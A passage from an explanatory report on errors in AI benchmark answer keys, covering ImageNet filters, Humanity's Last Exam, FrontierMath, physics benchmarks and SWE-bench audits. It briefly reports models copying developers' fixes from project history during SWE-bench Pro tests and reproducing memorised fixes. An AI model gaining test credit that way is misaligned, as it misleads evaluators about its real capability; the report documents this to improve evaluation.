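| All 66 in the main group fail | 4% | 61% |

Each time the share of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Benchmark makers hope to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, but only 11% of the images that survived the strictest filter fit that description.

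The classifiers often matched wrong labels, as the relaxed formula allows. By Guo's counts, the filter removed about four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong label. But it also removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images. A filter raises the share of faulty items whenever it removes a larger fraction of the correct items than of the faulty ones.

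In the same data, wrong labels made up a larger share of mistakes as classifiers improved, from 18% for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to 42% for the most accurate classifier in the main group.

Some published benchmarks have this problem more than others. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model got wrong in all 324 of the crops it saw. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet Guo found that the answer key had no correct label for 32% of the images that came from ImageNet. In ImageNet-A, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, though this figure rests on one volunteer's judgement of 140 images. ImageNet-A's filter removed images that classifiers got right, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, which may have helped. Guo's experiments suggest another cause. The filter let classifiers choose among only 200 labels,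 so it rejected more images without concentrating label errors any further.

These percentages don't carry over to expert questions, or even fully between image collections. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 pictures, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels, although the curve fitted to ImageNet predicted 46%. The effect could be stronger or weaker for expert questions. A model is much less likely to match a wrong formula in the answer key than a wrong label from a fixed list, so more faulty items should survive the filter. But current models also fail many sound expert questions, which lowers the share of faulty ones, and reviewers then remove some of both.

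The closest thing to an ordinary answer key in Guo's study is VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. For 19% of all the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that six models failed, that share was 66%. This measures disagreement among people, which is weaker evidence than a verified mistake. Guo is preparing a companion study of text benchmarks. Until it appears, the claim that faulty items collect among the expert questions that models fail rests on the arithmetic and on direct audits of the answer keys. Guo's code and data are also still unreleased, so other researchers can't yet fully check the image results.

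### Do errors only lower the ceiling?

One reply is that faulty items do little damage to comparisons, because a wrong answer key takes the same point from every model. That lowers the highest attainable score but doesn't change the ranking. On this view, a benchmark maker should estimate the ceiling, for instance from how often experts agree with the key, and trust comparisons between scores below it. For the full set of GPQA questions, that ceiling would be 74%. As a model's score rises above the ceiling, the benchmark increasingly rewards it for predicting question writers' mistakes.

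The algebra supports this reply when models are far apart. The gap between the scores of two models is

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂),

where the second term comes from faulty keys that one model matches more often than the other. With 5% faulty items, a true gap of ten points contributes 9.5 points to the first term, and the second term can never exceed five. The better model stays ahead.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can predict how a program's running time grows, simulates this by corrupting 15% of the labels. The gap between two models' scores changed much less when both were scored against the same wrong labels. Treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the uncertainty in the gap by a factor of two to three.

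Audits of real benchmarks mostly show that fixing errors changes model rankings little. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that removing wrong labels left the ranking of 34 image classifiers unchanged. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

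When models solve nearly all the sound items, their matches with faulty answer keys can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 99% of the sound items and matches 10% of the faulty keys, while model B solves 98% and matches 40%. If 5% of the items are faulty, A scores 94.6% and B scores 95.1%, so B ranks higher even though it solves fewer of the sound items.

Models differ in which wrong keys they match. The 2021 study also ranked its classifiers on the wrongly labelled images alone. NASNet, which came first of 34 with the original labels, fell to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. In *RePOPE* (2025), which corrected a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, most of the ranking stayed the same, but some models dropped to the bottom. When *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted statistically for noise across many benchmarks,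 the overall order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. The adjustment covers noise of every kind, so faulty keys may explain only part of the change.

GPQA-Diamond has reached this zone, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking of September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place differ by about one and a half questions out of 198, so correcting one or two answers in the key could change the leader. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

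The ceiling of GPQA-Diamond is also hard to determine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, far above the 74% agreement on the full set. The experts' own mistakes and the cleaner selection of Diamond questions explain part of the difference. But a model whose answers matched many faulty keys would also score high, so the score alone can't rule this out.

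Even if the ranking is right, readers can't interpret a score without knowing the highest possible score. In the failure filter example, a perfect model scores 79%, because only 190 of the 240 surviving items are sound. A model that scores 75% has solved 95% of the sound questions, but a reader who assumes the maximum is 100% will conclude that it still can't solve a quarter of the experts' questions.

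## How often have experts' answer keys in mathematics and science been wrong?

Finding out how high a model could score on a benchmark requires checking the answer key. Between July 2025 and September 2026, researchers did this for Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and six physics benchmarks. They found faults in between a quarter and three-fifths of the questions that experts had written specifically to test AI models, depending on the benchmark and on what they counted as a fault. The benchmarks' makers estimated fault rates of about 5% for FrontierMath at its release and about 15% for Humanity's Last Exam.

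### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for biology, published the first large check of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It covered the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how Crow, an AI agent that searches and reads scientific papers, looked for published evidence on the answers, and how independent subject experts also assessed them. An agent can go through far more papers per question than a person can, but a specialist is better at noticing that a paper deals with a slightly different case.

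According to Ríos, peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the first group more loosely, as incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

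A published finding that contradicts an answer is good evidence against it but not proof, because papers also contain mistakes and general statements in biology usually have exceptions. Checking answers against the literature is weakest for questions that contributors based on their own unpublished experiments.

Some of the disputes are about wording more than facts. In a Hacker News thread titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus quotes a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, the first in 2002, and each lasted about a millisecond. Oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, which supports the official answer. But theorists expect it to be a solid at room temperature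 and more reactive than its neighbours, and for almost all of 2002 there was none on Earth. A chemist who took the question to be about naturally occurring gases would answer radon.

Metacelsus complains that the authors were looking for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The exam's rules encouraged this, because any question that every model got wrong passed the failure filter, whether it was deep or only a trick.

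Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, put the error rate lower. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, a separate review with several experts per question found disagreement on about 18%. When they recounted those reviews and flagged every question on which even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%. They prefer the more lenient rule because sometimes only one reviewer knew of the old paper or basic concept that confirmed an answer. They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a paper proving the answer is using the wrong standard.

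The choice of rule therefore accounts for about seven of the twelve percentage points between 18% and FutureHouse's 30%, although the two reviews covered somewhat different questions. The makers are right that an answer most reviewers doubt can still be correct, because the knowledge needed to judge it may be rare. But a lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who has spotted a mistake, and the lenient rule then leaves a wrong answer in the key. Even 18% is high for an exam on which developers advertise improvements of a few points.

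### A corrected version of the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops language models and tests them on this exam. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the author's written solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and reviewers inside Alibaba considered both the experts' verdicts and the models' answers. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions that looked repairable, and the internal reviewers chose between the proposals or merged them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain because the reviewers disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

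73% is too high an estimate of how much of the exam is wrong, because many revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer revised. On those questions alone, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all the text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If the whole rise came from the revised questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only exam. The same division gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the last two. (The paper's text and table differ on the gains of most models, by about one point at most.) Some of these revisions only repaired notation, while some of the uncertain questions must also be faulty, so the true share of faulty questions could be higher or lower than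 26%.

Speculative decoding is a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. In one revised question, a computer scientist had asked what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the algorithm's formula gives when the two models are identical. The new answer is plainly right in theory, but an engineer who had run the check on real hardware might still defend the original. Adding "theoretically" or "in practice" to the question would have prevented the dispute.

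Other corrections are less open to dispute. A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses for a cluster of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, so no lipid could match them. With the right masses, each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin.

The seven models kept the same order after the corrections, except that the new scores broke one tie. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, because the model had been confident in many answers that were wrong under the old key but right under the new one. This is some evidence that the new key is better, but the reviewers had seen models' answers before making their decisions, so the new key is not fully independent of the models.

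Even with the new key, the seven models answered only 43–52% of the revised questions correctly. Either most of these questions had been hard as well as faulty, or some were still faulty after the repairs.

The team's results vary by subject. For the mathematics questions that had not passed unchanged, reviewers judged 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong. In physics, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and left most of the others undecided.

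### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that one in 20 FrontierMath problems was faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues thought this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks. According to the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru, which cites the benchmark's technical report, the second reviewers found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two with answers that were too easy to guess in a sample of 35 problems.

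Two wrong answers in 35 problems is 5.7%, so the figure of one in 20 probably includes only wrong answers. If no problem had both a wrong answer and missing assumptions, 8 of the 35 (23%) had one or the other. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

Eighteen months later, Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark with the help of AI models. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

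Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists what changed:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The human reviewers ended up with more faulty problems than the AI models had reported, even though they would be expected to reject some of the models' flags. Epoch may have corrected lesser errors as well as fatal ones, or the reviewers may have found faults that the models had missed. The changelog gives only the counts, without identifying the reviewers, listing how many flags they rejected, or sorting the errors by kind.

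Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog and so a weak source, calls the errors "small but critical". That description fits the fact that Epoch could repair 135 of the 147 faulty problems. When a problem has a single numerical answer, one missing condition or dropped factor changes the answer but leaves the mathematical idea intact. Tier 4 seems to have been different, since Epoch removed more than a third of its faulty problems, compared with 4% in the easier tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair once their solutions fail.

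The corrections raised scores without much change in the order of the models, but they considerably change how the old scores should be interpreted. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy's site, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 before the correction, which a reader in early 2026 would have taken to mean that the model failed about half of the mathematics. Only 57% of those problems were free of errors, so the model could have solved up to about nine-tenths of the sound ones. The true share is probably lower, because the model probably matched the key on some faulty problems, for instance by guessing an assumption that the author had left out.

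Outsiders can't repeat this audit because only twelve of the problems are public. But Epoch reviewed every problem, including those that models had solved. It also had reason to be careful, since it was reporting that two-fifths of the problems in its best-known product were faulty.

### Six physics benchmarks

Physicists who used the leading models in their research reported that the models were strong, yet GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-style physics problems, and 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics). Ansari and colleagues chose six benchmarks to investigate this discrepancy. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics adapt existing exercises and examination questions. CritPt, HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, consist of original questions written by experts.

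For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, faculty members and researchers chose problems in their own subfields and reviewed them regardless of whether the model had answered correctly. Each problem had one reviewer, who sketched an approach before reading any official solution and then corrected the question or answer if necessary.

The other four benchmarks got a lighter check. Physics PhD students reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They chose an area of expertise and could skip up to 15 questions outside it, so reviewers were matched less closely to subjects. Each student saw a preliminary review by an AI model before giving a verdict, which made the verdicts of students who read the same review less independent.

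| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty questions found | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 83.0% of 100 | 92.1% of 82 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 |
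| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 |

The before and after scores cover different sets of questions, as the last two columns show. In the first four rows, the number of faulty questions is a minimum, because nobody checked the questions that the model got right. On HLE-Physics, for example, at least 43% of the text-only questions were faulty, according to these reviewers.

Some of the faults are easy to see. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three values, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. Presumably someone cut it out of a longer exercise. A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring with friction can ever return to its resting position sooner when the friction is below the critical value. The answer key has "no", but with less friction the particle can get there sooner and then overshoot, so the model's "yes"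 was right. The author may have meant "return and stay there", but the question doesn't include that condition.

When an expert-written question is faulty, the reason is often that it leaves out a convention. One CritPt problem was to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting magnetic particles, to three decimal places. Physicists commonly write the interaction in one of two ways, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the problem by adding the formula for the energy.

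### Where the extra points came from

The six rises in the table have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based grading programs, the main cause was bad grading. These two benchmarks account for 88 of the 95 grader errors the reviewers found. In one PRISM-Physics problem about a diver slowing down in water, all four of the model's answers agreed with the key, but the program gave it zero. A grader that recognises equivalent formulas gives credit for such answers, which raises the score.

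HLE-Physics had only four grader errors. GPT-5.6-Sol's score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. The whole rise from 47.3% to 78.7% therefore comes from dropping 86 questions, and the new score's accuracy depends on whether the audit was right to judge them faulty.

Reviewers sometimes disagreed about that judgement. For 13 HLE-Physics questions, one reviewer blamed the question or key, another blamed the model, and a third decided. If all 13 were dropped but were really the model's mistakes, restoring them would lower the corrected score to about 71%, still far above 47%. Ansari and colleagues add that the model often produced a correct solution to a question with a wrong key, so the dropped questions included ones it could solve. Still, checking only one model's failures biases the remaining set of questions in that model's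 favour.

CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence, because the reviewers kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grading before and after. They repaired 29 of them, and the model's correct answers rose from about 30 to about 43. But a repair can change the task. One question lists four statements about a quantum model of a magnet and asks which are true. The original key chose the first and third. GPT-5.6-Sol chose the first and second, which is defensible for the question as worded. The third statement said that the correlation between particles falls to zero as they get farther apart, but in this case an outside field tilts all the particles the same way, so the ordinary correlation levels off above zero. The reviewer rewrote the statement to use a different measure of correlation, which does fall to zero. After this and other clarifications, the first three statements were all true,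 and the model chose all three.

Part of a physicist's skill is noticing which assumption a problem needs, and a question no longer tests this once the repair states the assumption. Ansari and colleagues say that their repairs did not simplify the intended physics. This is believable where the repair added a missing convention, which even a skilled physicist could not have worked out. It is less obvious where the reviewer narrowed a statement until it became true.

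Little of the rise in CritPt scores came from repairing questions. The first 50 points came from a change in how the Yale team ran and graded the test. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the team reviewed. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two raised the score to 87.5%.

Leaving out 14 of the 70 problems can explain only a small part of that gap. The 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models independently of their developers. If the model had failed all 14 of the omitted problems in that run, its score on the other 56 would have been only 40.4%. At least 42 points must therefore come from other differences, such as the grader, the answer key and the tools available to the model.

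The answer key is the hardest of these to assess because CritPt's official solutions are secret, and the Yale reviewers had to derive their own. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, not to flaws in the questions. The wording was the same, but the official answers could still be wrong. Either a faulty official key or a faulty official grader would produce this gap, and the aggregate scores are not enough to tell which is at fault. The Yale results could also be wrong, because each problem had a single reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, and a mistake shared by the reviewer and the model would count as a correct answer.

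Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version. This score is similar to Yale's, but it only weakly supports Yale's result, because the model, corrections and grader were all different and Anthropic was testing its own product. The number of corrected statements is more informative, because it suggests that Yale's reviewers were not unusually strict in judging 21 of 56 problems faulty.

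### What changed in the comparison of models

Correcting the expert-written benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the six models that the Yale team tested on them. The one change was on CMT-Benchmark, where Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, fell from a narrow first place to third. Bad grading changed the ranking more. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was last of three models before the audit and first after it. A program that compares the form of two formulas penalises models for their notation, which varies from one model to another.

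The corrections also widened some of the gaps between models' scores. GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points on CritPt before the audit and by 33 points afterwards, although Gemini was tested without tools. Differences in ability show up less in the scores when a benchmark consists mostly of points that no model can earn.

In the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions, 19 of them from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues found three patterns in these failures that would be familiar to a physics teacher.

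The model sometimes answered a related question instead of the one asked. In all four attempts at one problem, it correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the problem called for the sum of the numbers themselves. In another, it used the one wavelength the question excluded.

It also overlooked special cases. It agreed that a certain material must be superconducting, although the question allowed a setting in which electrons cannot move between sites, so no current can flow. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it misapplied the rule that the centre of mass keeps to its original path. That rule describes all the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times, so the rule alone doesn't determine where they land.

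In these examples the model got the physics right but didn't check its answer against the question. The people who wrote the faulty items made similar mistakes when they left out a case or didn't check the last line of a solution.

### Why the first estimates were too low

The audits all found that expert-written questions contain far more errors than their makers first believed. The Yale counts also suggest that they contain more errors than textbook exercises do. Reviewers found 13 to 26 faulty questions per hundred in the three benchmarks that use existing exercises, and 43 per hundred in HLE-Physics. All four figures are minimums. The model had up to five tries at each HLE-Physics question but only one at each question in UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, which should have sent fewer HLE-Physics questions to review. A likely reason for the higher error rate is that students have worked through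 textbook exercises for years, and some complain when the answer at the back of the book is wrong, while a new research-level question may have had only two or three readers before it goes into a benchmark.

Those readers also had an easier job than the later auditors. Under the five-minute rule, reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify long solutions, and a reader following the author's solution can easily miss an assumption the author left unstated. The Yale reviewers of CritPt had no official solution and had to derive the answer themselves, which exposes such gaps.

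The early estimates also defined error narrowly. The published rate for FrontierMath seems to have left out missing assumptions, which were three times as common as wrong answers in the sample. The distinction matters little for a model's score, since a model that makes a different reasonable assumption is still marked wrong.

Stronger models mainly changed how Epoch searched for errors. When Epoch did its first review in 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath, so reviewers could learn almost nothing from a disagreement between a model and the answer key. By 2026 models solved about half of the problems, and reviewers could use disagreements to decide where to look. Epoch could then search all 350 problems instead of paying mathematicians to re-derive a few dozen.

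Some of the later figures may be too high. An auditor who expects to find faults will mark a problem as faulty for leaving out a convention that most specialists would have guessed. A fairer first estimate would come from experts who solve a random sample of problems without seeing the author's solutions. For a benchmark with FrontierMath's error rate, a sample of 100 problems would give a figure accurate to within about ten percentage points. This would take 100 days of specialist work at a day per problem.

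## Does running the code remove the need for a correct answer key?

Many of the faults found in the mathematics and physics audits were in answers that experts had written. Programming tasks can have a similar problem. A computer can run the model's code and check whether it works, but someone still has to write the tests that define "works", and those tests can reject correct code.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

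SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source software projects that keep their code on the website GitHub. A user reports a problem, called an issue, and a developer then submits a change that fixes it. The developer usually includes new tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and check the results.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both groups.

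The tests are therefore the answer key, and the developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The developers chose to retire the setting. Their test requires a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the model can't read, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

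### Three reviewers per task

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its risk assessments, so in 2024 it had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them independently reviewed each task, judging whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of the three reported a serious fault. Humanity's Last Exam preferred a much looser rule, under which a lone objection did not count.

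Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear problem descriptions. The screening rejected 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

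### The audit of Verified

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

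In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that isn't in the issue. For example, users of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the type of each variable. The developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A model that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails because the test file can't load.

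In another 26 tasks, the tests check features that the task description doesn't mention. One issue is about a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that misses the solution zero for certain equations. The developer fixed this together with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

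The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but the audit covered only 138 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If no model could pass any of the 82, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the other tasks. According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, SWE-bench's original authors put the maximum at 87–95%.

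All 82 tasks had passed the strict 2024 screening. Olivia Watkins, one of the researchers, told Latent Space that it is much easier to find a fault in a task by looking at a very capable model's best attempt than by considering the task in the abstract. The 2024 reviewers had few such attempts to look at.

### Contamination as another explanation

Tests that reject correct code lower scores, but OpenAI's audit also found evidence of contamination, which inflates them. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option in about version 4.1.

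OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the developer's fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code that one fix had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the fixes in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from this. OpenAI publishes examples without a count of the affected tasks. The Django example is weaker evidence than the word-for-word quotations, since an experienced Django developer might know the release notes too.

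Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a model can also pass an unfair test without remembering anything, by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the surrounding code. They suggest asking models for such details with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. They leave this experiment to future work, so how much memory contributes to scores on Verified remains unknown.

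OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Eight months later, *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, still called Verified the "de facto standard" for testing coding agents.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. The public part has 731 tasks. The best model at launch, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

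Pro's makers had tried to avoid both of Verified's problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts turned each issue into a problem statement with a list of requirements, and people checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. To reduce contamination, the makers took the public tasks from projects whose licences make AI companies less likely to train on the code. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found less contamination than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety switched its public dashboard to Pro, as it announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

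The top score on the public tasks rose to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which often settles points the instructions leave open. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

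Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed their own opinion from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

The faults were of four main kinds:

- overly strict tests, which require a particular implementation that the instructions don't specify;
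- underspecified instructions, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and a model could not reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete solution pass;
- misleading instructions, which contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of misleading instructions. The task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

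The engineers' and agents' choices of fault category overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers selected for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so they were not fully independent, and neither could find a fault that the filter had missed.

The top score also shows that models can pass some of the broken tasks. Passing every other task would give a score of only 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken 30%. It could have done so through low-coverage tests, lucky guesses or memory.

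Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying the developer's fix from the project's history, The Decoder reports. Unlike contamination, this copying happens during the test, so blocking access to the fix prevents it.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. In February, it had already praised privately written tasks graded by humans. It also warned that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

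### Who else has checked?

OpenAI was auditing benchmarks that people use to rank its own products. The Decoder noted in February that calling a benchmark contaminated can hurt rivals who score well on it. Removing Pro also helped OpenAI in at least one ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced it with the DeepSWE benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's agent running Opus 4.8, which had 73. But Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI had recommended Pro when Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models on it.

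A more practical objection is that other researchers can't check OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the company published its findings from both audits but not its task labels. Others have therefore had to repeat the work.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, criticised Pro's grading two months before OpenAI did. It used a language model to judge attempts at 30 of Pro's tasks. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), Datacurve found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts, which is roughly the sum of those figures. The sum is the overall error rate only if both figures are shares of all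 attempts. If one is a share of correct solutions and the other of wrong ones, the overall rate is between 8.5% and 24%. The sample is also small, and Datacurve's own benchmark competes with Pro.

Scale AI's own revision largely confirms OpenAI's findings. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks with AI agents and 23 engineers. They discarded 89 tasks and released the other 642 as a new version after repairing 391 of them.

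| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading scripts or the computing environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But over half of these tasks had faults in the grading scripts or the environment, such as a script that ran a project's whole test suite instead of the relevant part. The first three rows, which correspond most closely to OpenAI's four kinds of fault, add up to 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review.

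On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four of the 642. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access during the test because a leading model had earlier copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. They acknowledge that blocking access doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

One of their results suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. Every model setup had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were later repaired. With the new wording, all the leading systems solve 15. If the models had been reproducing the original fixes from memory, they should have passed with the old wording too.

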